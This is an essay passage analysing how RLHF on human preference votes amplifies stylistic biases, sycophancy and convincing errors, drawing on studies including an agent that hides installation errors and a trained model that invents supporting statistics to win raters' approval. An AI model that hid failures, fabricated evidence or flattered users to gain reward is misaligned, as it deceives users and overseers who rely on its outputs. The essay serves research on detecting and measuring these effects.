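Assertive and hesitant answers are now both correct 70% of the time, so a rater can't use tone to judge whether an answer is correct. A rater who still trusts assertive answers at the old rate will be overconfident in them by 16 percentage points. The source's knowledge hasn't changed, and a rater couldn't tell from any single answer that its tone had stopped being informative.

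The same calculation is simpler in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction measures how informative the cue is. For the assertive tone it starts at $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.7$ and falls to 1.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, they changed a question about Geronimo's tribe to ask about the tribe of "this chief". For about a third of the incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer. When they did answer, they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones.

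For an answer without a hedge, the last fraction is therefore

$$\frac{1 - 0.111}{1 - 0.247} \approx 1.18$$

Seeing no hedge should raise a reader's estimate that an answer is correct only from about 56% to 60%. A hedge is more informative and should lower the estimate to 36%, but only about one in six answers had one. Missing details in some questions made errors more common, but even on the complete questions alone, the absence of a hedge raises the odds that an answer is correct by the same factor of 1.18. Readers of these models would have had good reason to be wary of hedged answers but very little reason to trust unhedged ones.

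### Four choices between answers

A rater can make a mistake by picking the answer that serves the asker worse or by choosing without a good reason. Either mistake can happen without the other, as when a careless rater happens to pick the better answer.

One answer says, "Wrap the loaf and freeze it, because bread goes stale faster in the fridge." Another says, "Freezing, the loaf having been wrapped, is preferable, staling being faster in the case of the fridge." A rater can reasonably prefer the first because it is easier to follow and harder to misread, but shouldn't rate it as more accurate, since both answers give the same facts.

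A calibrated source states its claims as firmly as its record warrants. Raters can reasonably prefer a confident answer from such a source to another source's guess, even though the confident answer will sometimes be wrong. But they need some evidence of that record, and Arena voters usually have none because they don't know which model wrote which answer.

A rater who knows that water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain is right to prefer an answer that says so plainly over one that says it "may perhaps" do so, because the hedge is needless. A rater who doesn't know this and always picks the plain version will be right in this case by luck, but will choose wrongly when the doubt is justified.

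Someone has picked too many green beans and asks how to keep them. One answer has neat headings and good advice on washing and trimming, but says that an hour in boiling water makes sealed jars of beans safe to keep in a cupboard all winter. The other is a badly spelled note that says to freeze them. Boiling water isn't hot enough to reliably destroy botulism spores, which can grow in a sealed jar and produce a deadly toxin. A rater who prefers the polished answer is making a mistake, however good the rest of it is, even if they couldn't have been expected to know about the spores.

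Let $v$ be the benefit of the better presentation to each reader, $q$ the chance that a reader comes to harm because of the false sentence, and $h$ the size of that harm. The polished answer is worse overall if

$$qh > v$$

If the headings are worth one unit to each reader and a case of botulism does 100,000 units of harm, the polished answer does more harm than good once more than one reader in 100,000 falls ill. A vote counts the same whether the winning answer had better headings or saved someone from being poisoned, so a model can have an excellent win rate and still occasionally give dangerous answers.

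### Why a preference score can't establish honesty

A model's honesty depends on whether its statements match what it has reason to believe, but a rater sees only the statements. Two models might both write, "Bread goes stale faster in the fridge." One has learned this from many reliable sources. The other has conflicting evidence and internally estimates only a 50% chance that the claim is true. The second model has presented a guess as a fact, but a rater can't tell the two answers apart.

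A rater's score $S(x, y)$ depends on the question $x$ and the text of the answer $y$, while honesty $H(x, y, e)$ also depends on the model's evidence $e$. Two models can give the same answer to a question while having different evidence, and they then get the same score even though their honesty differs. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because none of them depends on the evidence.

DeVilling's essay distinguishes a model's internal confidence from the confidence its wording conveys. The internal confidence can be perfectly calibrated, but if the model words an answer it is 70% sure of as "The answer is X", readers never learn about the 30% risk of error. Terranova and colleagues likewise note that models' hedges often fail to match their internal confidence. A researcher studying honesty therefore has to estimate that confidence separately and compare it with the wording.

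DeVilling proposes a ratio for this purpose:

$$\Phi = \frac{E[\text{confidence}]}{E[\text{evidence support}]}$$

The top is the average confidence that the wording expresses, and the bottom is the average strength of the evidence. A value well above 1 means that the model overclaims, and a value well below 1 means that it is too timid. But opposite errors can cancel out. A model that expresses 90% confidence in claims with 50% support, and 50% confidence in an equal number of claims with 90% support, gets

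$$\Phi = \frac{(0.9+0.5)/2}{(0.5+0.9)/2} = 1$$

That is a perfect score for a model whose wording misleads readers every time. Averaging the squared gaps between each claim's confidence and its evidence would avoid the problem, but it would still require a reliable measure of that evidence, which DeVilling acknowledges nobody yet has.

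## What training on these scores does to a model

A style that wins two or three extra votes per hundred can move a model a place or two on a leaderboard. The same style can have a much larger effect in training, because RLHF makes a model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If a firm tone or a bulleted list earns a slightly higher reward on most questions, the trained model may use it almost every time.

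### How a small preference grows

In the last step of RLHF, developers look for the answer probabilities that, for each question $x$, maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $\pi$ stands for the trained model's probabilities and $\pi_0$ for the starting model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first have moved from the second. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the developer penalises that movement, so a small $\beta$ allows a lot of drift. The best solution has a simple form:

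$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its reward. For any two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, it follows that

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

Suppose two answers make the same claims, but raters slightly favour the style of one, so its reward is 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would prefer that answer 52.5% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the favoured style by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4.

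| $\beta$ | Odds of the favoured style multiply by | Share of answers in that style, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99% |

When $\beta$ is 1, the model uses the style exactly as often as raters chose it. When $\beta$ is 0.05, it uses the style in 88% of its answers, although the raters' preference is just as mild. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so a value of $\beta$ means little without knowing the scale of the rewards. The formula gives the ideal solution, which real training moves toward but does not reach.

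Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If the answers differ only in style, even a tiny bonus for one style decides which answer is kept. A model that uses the favoured style half the time will use it in at least one of four answers 94% of the time, and an answer in that style will then be kept.

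### Why style moves most when knowledge runs out

Fradkin and colleagues estimate from Arena votes that an answer three times as long as a perfect one gains 0.39 for its length and loses 0.29 for a small mistake. The net advantage of 0.10 equals the style bonus above, so training on those votes with $\beta$ at 0.05 would also multiply the odds of the long, flawed answer by 7.4.

A long answer without the mistake would do even better, with an advantage of 0.39. Suppose a model starts out giving the short perfect answer and the long flawed one equally often. If it never gives a long perfect answer, training raises the flawed one to 88% of its answers. If 1% of its answers are long and perfect at the start, training raises those to about 86%, and the flawed answer falls to 13%.

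Training can only increase the frequency of answers the model already gives sometimes. When the model can produce a correct, well-presented answer, the rewards for correctness and style both favor it. When it can't produce a correct answer, its possible answers are all about equally wrong, so their rewards differ only because of presentation.

The effect of training also depends on how certain the model was at the start. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises a probability of 50% to about 88%, but a probability of 1% to only about 7%. A model that almost always gives the right answer to a question will therefore still almost always give it after training, even if raters slightly prefer a wrong one.

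### Agreeing with a mistaken user

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies this formula to sycophancy, defined as endorsing a user's false belief. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the quantity above.) They prove that training makes a model more sycophantic when answers that agree with the user are over-represented among those with the highest rewards.

They then ask how raters must vote to produce such a reward. The effect of mild training depends on whether agreeing answers get a higher reward than correcting ones on average. A reward model that fits the votes perfectly will favour agreement if the average log-odds of an agreeing answer beating a correcting one are above zero.

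This is a different condition from agreeing answers winning most votes. Suppose agreeing answers get 60% of votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. They win 54% of votes overall, but their average log-odds are

$$0.9 \times \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -0.09$$

so the average reward slightly favours correcting the user. Raters who are lenient about small errors but very harsh on gross ones can therefore still push a model the right way. Stronger training weakens this protection, because it favours the few answers with the very highest rewards, and some of those may be agreeing ones.

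Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then had a language model write 64 answers to each question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

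On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the rest, which were the majority, it made agreement less common. The direction of the bias predicted whether agreement rose or fell. But the experiment started from finished reward models, so it doesn't show that human raters were the source of the bias.

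Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, and the penalty is just large enough to cancel the advantage of agreeing. This requires detecting agreement reliably, which is hard when a user only implies a belief or an answer only half endorses it. They have not yet tested whether the correction preserves the other benefits of training.

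### When raters see only part of the result

A rater who judges an AI agent's work may see even less of what matters than someone rating a chatbot's answer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. If the log shows no errors, the user can't tell whether the assistant never attempted the installation or failed at it and hid the errors.

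Suppose a failed installation is worth −4 to the user and an untouched computer is worth 0. A rater who sees a clean log thinks there is a 75% chance that the assistant changed nothing and a 25% chance that it hid a failure. The rater values the clean log at

$$0.75 \times 0 + 0.25 \times (-4) = -1$$

and a log with a visible error at −4. After a failure, hiding the error raises the score by 3 and helps the user not at all.

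Lang and colleagues write $G$ for the true value of what the AI did and $G_{\text{obs}}$ for the value a rater expects after seeing part of it. They define two errors:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is how much the rater overestimates the result, which is 3 in the example, and $E^-$ is how much the rater underestimates it. RLHF rewards a high $G_{\text{obs}}$, and

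$$G_{\text{obs}} = G + E^+ - E^-$$

An AI can therefore raise its score by doing better work, by getting raters to overestimate it more, or by getting them to underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF produces an AI that is worse than the best possible one but looks better to raters, it must show "deceptive inflation", where raters overestimate it more, or "overjustification", where it sacrifices real value to make a good impression, or both. An AI can do either without intending to. The researchers' example of overjustification is an assistant that clutters its output with needlessly detailed logs.

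The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who otherwise weigh outcomes sensibly, assumptions that Lang and colleagues consider optimistic. The problem would disappear if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the AI behaves, because they would then know how often a log looks clean despite a failure. If developers know what raters believe when they see a given log, they can sometimes work out the true values from the votes, but in other cases several answers fit the same votes.

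A false claim about bread poses a similar problem, because the rater can read the claim but can't observe the starch to check it. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study were in the same position when they rated a chatbot before learning what they had bought.

### An experiment with timed raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's errors harder to spot. It compared the same model before and after RLHF, whereas Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 with another company's model.

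In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, were given the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Each task had 250 questions.

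For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model in two ways. One used a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and the other a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. Students in a pilot study had checked programs similarly, with a few simple tests.

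The table shows the effects of training. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
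| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to the model getting different questions wrong.

The figures for the general reward model also show where the extra approval went. About half of the model's answers were right both before and after training. On that basis, a 9.4-point rise in approval and a 7.4-point rise in wrong verdicts mean that approval of wrong answers rose by about 17 points and approval of right answers by about 2. (The 17 points cover all wrong answers, including those to questions that the model got wrong only once.)

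Raters remained careful after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on the trained programming model's code (558 seconds against 540). The untrained reading model often exposed its errors by arguing for one answer and then the other, or by inventing irrelevant evidence. After training, it argued consistently and invented evidence that fitted its argument. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a rater cited them as proof that the answer was right. The trained programming model's code was harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test that a rater wrote.

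In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for being correct. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less. The reading model's explanations were often unconvincing, because the reward did not depend on them, and raters tended to mark themselves unsure. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading answers, since the training method was otherwise the same.

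### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reading task was close to impossible for the model. The program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it classified 86% to 89% as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage.

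The model therefore usually couldn't produce the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The amplification formula predicts the largest shift towards presentation under these conditions, because correctness can't raise the reward.

They then gave the full passage to both models. The original language model couldn't process such long texts, so they switched to a newer one, Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the language model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. The detailed training curves start at 36% and end at 70%. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so part of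 that rise probably came from the language model learning to finish answers in the required format.

The missing passages are only part of the explanation. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but cut the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy hardly rose above chance. But unlike in the original set-up, it did not fall as the reward rose. The model or the instructions must also have contributed, but the researchers did not test these separately.

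They reran only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the study with human raters. Their result shows that the trained model became more accurate, but not whether its remaining errors became easier or harder to spot. Suppose its false approval rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, just as in the original study. The share of all answers that were wrong but approved would still have fallen, from

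$$0.51 \times 0.467 \approx 24\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.28 \times 0.702 \approx 20\%$$

Users would have met fewer convincing errors overall, although each error would have been more dangerous.

The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense, unreadable ones. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, and the original result may largely hold.

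The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. Real raters don't have time to check a long source for every answer, and a reward model that wasn't given the passage was meant to imitate them. The researchers said they had never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded it for doing so. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this.

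The reply is reasonable about the reward model, since raters often lack the information they need. It is less convincing about the shortened passages, which limited the information available to the model itself and had nothing to do with raters. The paper also presents its set-up as standard practice. Its appendix omits the passage from both the reward model's and the language model's listed inputs, so a reader couldn't have spotted the problem there.

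The study with human raters is still informative because those raters did have the passage. It shows that a model can learn to mislead people when it can't find the right answer and the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't show how often those conditions occur in ordinary training, so the rise from 46.7% to 70.2% is a poor estimate of what RLHF usually does.

### Do reward models exaggerate human tastes?

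A reward model might copy raters' habits faithfully or exaggerate them before the language model's training begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. An AI model rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three votes per pair. Four reward models, all trained on one public collection of preferences, scored the same pairs.

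Averaged over the five features, more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's (+0.36). The results varied widely by feature. Reward models scored the more list-like answer higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often, so the models reproduced a strong human preference. They also scored flattering answers higher about as often as people chose them. They differed most from people on vagueness and jargon, where their scores conflicted with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

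The training data suggest how this happened with jargon. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the preferred answer was the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, technical terms often come with real expertise, and raters may have been rewarding the expertise. When the researchers added technical terms without any extra content, people liked the answers less, but the reward models still scored them higher. A reward model trained only on which answer won has no direct way to tell the two apart. (The collection combines many datasets, so some of its labels may not come from people.)

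Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the losing answer had been made vaguer, wordier or otherwise worse in one of these ways. The reward models' conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% of pairs to 32.5%, mostly through improvement on vagueness and jargon. Conflict rose slightly for lists and flattery, because the models had not been giving these too much weight and the extra pairs pushed them too far against both.

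*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. Zhou and colleagues also found a heavy penalty for hedges in the reward model they examined.

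The effect of length varied among the five reward models. On school mathematics problems, the oldest model chose correct answers more often when those answers were padded from about 170 words to about 480. Several newer models chose the padded answers less often, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

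All five reward models also tended to side with a mistaken user. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model got right by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

The researchers reduced some of these biases without retraining. They found a direction in a reward model's internal activity that separated hedged from unhedged answers, and removed it before the model computed its score. This reduced the penalty for hedging and left accuracy on a standard benchmark unchanged at 70.1%. The same method failed for the bias toward agreeing with users, because it also made the reward models less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were right.

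Fein and colleagues did not have human raters judge the same answers, so their results show that reward models have these biases but not that the biases are stronger than those of human raters. They also did not train a language model on the scores. Reward models seem to exaggerate some human preferences, match others and occasionally reverse them, so a developer has to check each feature separately.

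### Training that made answers more accurate

Preference training can also improve accuracy. InstructGPT is an early example, and Ouyang and colleagues measured its truthfulness separately from preference. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, the model it started from. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the request, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

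InstructGPT was trained on contractors' example answers before it was trained on preferences, so the improvement can't all be credited to RLHF. The figures for invented information also depend on human labelers, who may miss the more convincing inventions. But the improvement is large and hard to reconcile with the idea that training on human preferences teaches models only to persuade. InstructGPT also sometimes gave "long hedging answers to simple questions", so raters' dislike of hedges had not removed them all.

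The improvement fits the amplification formula. Invented details are easier to spot when a rater has the source text, and GPT-3 could already summarise without inventing anything in more than half of cases. The reward could therefore distinguish good answers from bad ones, and the model could produce good ones. The same was true of Llama 3.1 once Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages. By contrast, the imitation models in Gudibande and colleagues' study could copy ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge.

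### Feedback from users and from paid raters

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's own checks had not prevented its release. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI account that attributes this kind of decline to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

It is weaker evidence about paid raters. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they attribute this to feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from feedback from paid raters. Unlike most paid raters, users judge answers to their own questions and have no instructions to follow. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to confirm a business idea has a personal stake in hearing that it is brilliant.

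Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers. People who believe something false tend to put it in their questions, then prefer the answer that agrees with them. An independent rater is less likely to share that belief. Nobody has tested the conjecture by having question writers and independent raters rate the same answers.

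If this is right, Arena votes carry some of the same risk as user feedback, because Arena visitors also write their own questions. But they compare two answers, whereas a ChatGPT user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer may never see a franker one.

### What a preference win after training shows

Developers often report that raters prefer a trained model to its starting version. This shows that training changed the answers in a way raters liked, but not which change they liked. The reward model's score can't show that either, because training optimizes for it.

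Suppose raters accept a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, raters approve

$$A = pt + (1-p)f$$

of all answers. Take a starting model that is right half the time, with raters who accept 70% of its correct answers and 45% of its wrong ones. They approve 57.5% of its answers. If training raises approval to 63.5%, accuracy may have risen from 50% to 74%. Or accuracy may not have changed at all, and raters now accept 57% of the wrong answers instead of 45%.

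In this example, making wrong answers convincing enough that raters accept one percentage point more of them raises approval by half a point, while a one-point gain in accuracy raises it by only a quarter of a point. If the model is already right 90% of the time, making its wrong answers more convincing by the same amount adds only a tenth of a point. If raters are better at their work, accepting 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, each extra point of accuracy adds 0.7 points, which makes accuracy more rewarding to learn.

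A developer who wants to know what a win means could take these measurements before and after training:

- **Accuracy on the same questions.** Reference labels show whether more answers are correct, whatever raters thought of them.
- **False approval where both versions are wrong.** A rise means that errors have become more convincing. The developer should also measure approval of correct answers, in case raters have simply become more trusting.
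- **Preference after a change of style.** An editor rewrites each version's answers in the other's style without changing the claims, and new raters compare them.
- **Confidence against evidence.** The developer compares how sure the wording sounds with the probability that the model assigns internally to each claim.

Comparing the two models' answers in the same style can show roughly how much of a win comes from presentation. If the trained model wins 65% of votes with its own style and 52% when both use the starting model's style, its advantage in log-odds falls from 0.62 to 0.08, so about seven eighths of that advantage came from presentation. Some of that may be a real benefit, such as clearer instructions, so raters should also try using the answers for the task.

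To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approval from 45% to 55%, a developer needs raters' verdicts on about 400 wrong answers from each version of the model. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the developer has to check about 4,000 answers from each version to find that many. Using questions that the model is known to get wrong would reduce the checking, but these may be harder than usual, and raters may miss more of the errors in the answers.

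To find out whether raters' mistakes caused the change, the developer would also need to train a second copy of the starting model, using raters who have sources and time to read them. If both models win by the same margin but false approval rises only for the one trained with hurried raters, those raters' mistakes are the likely cause.
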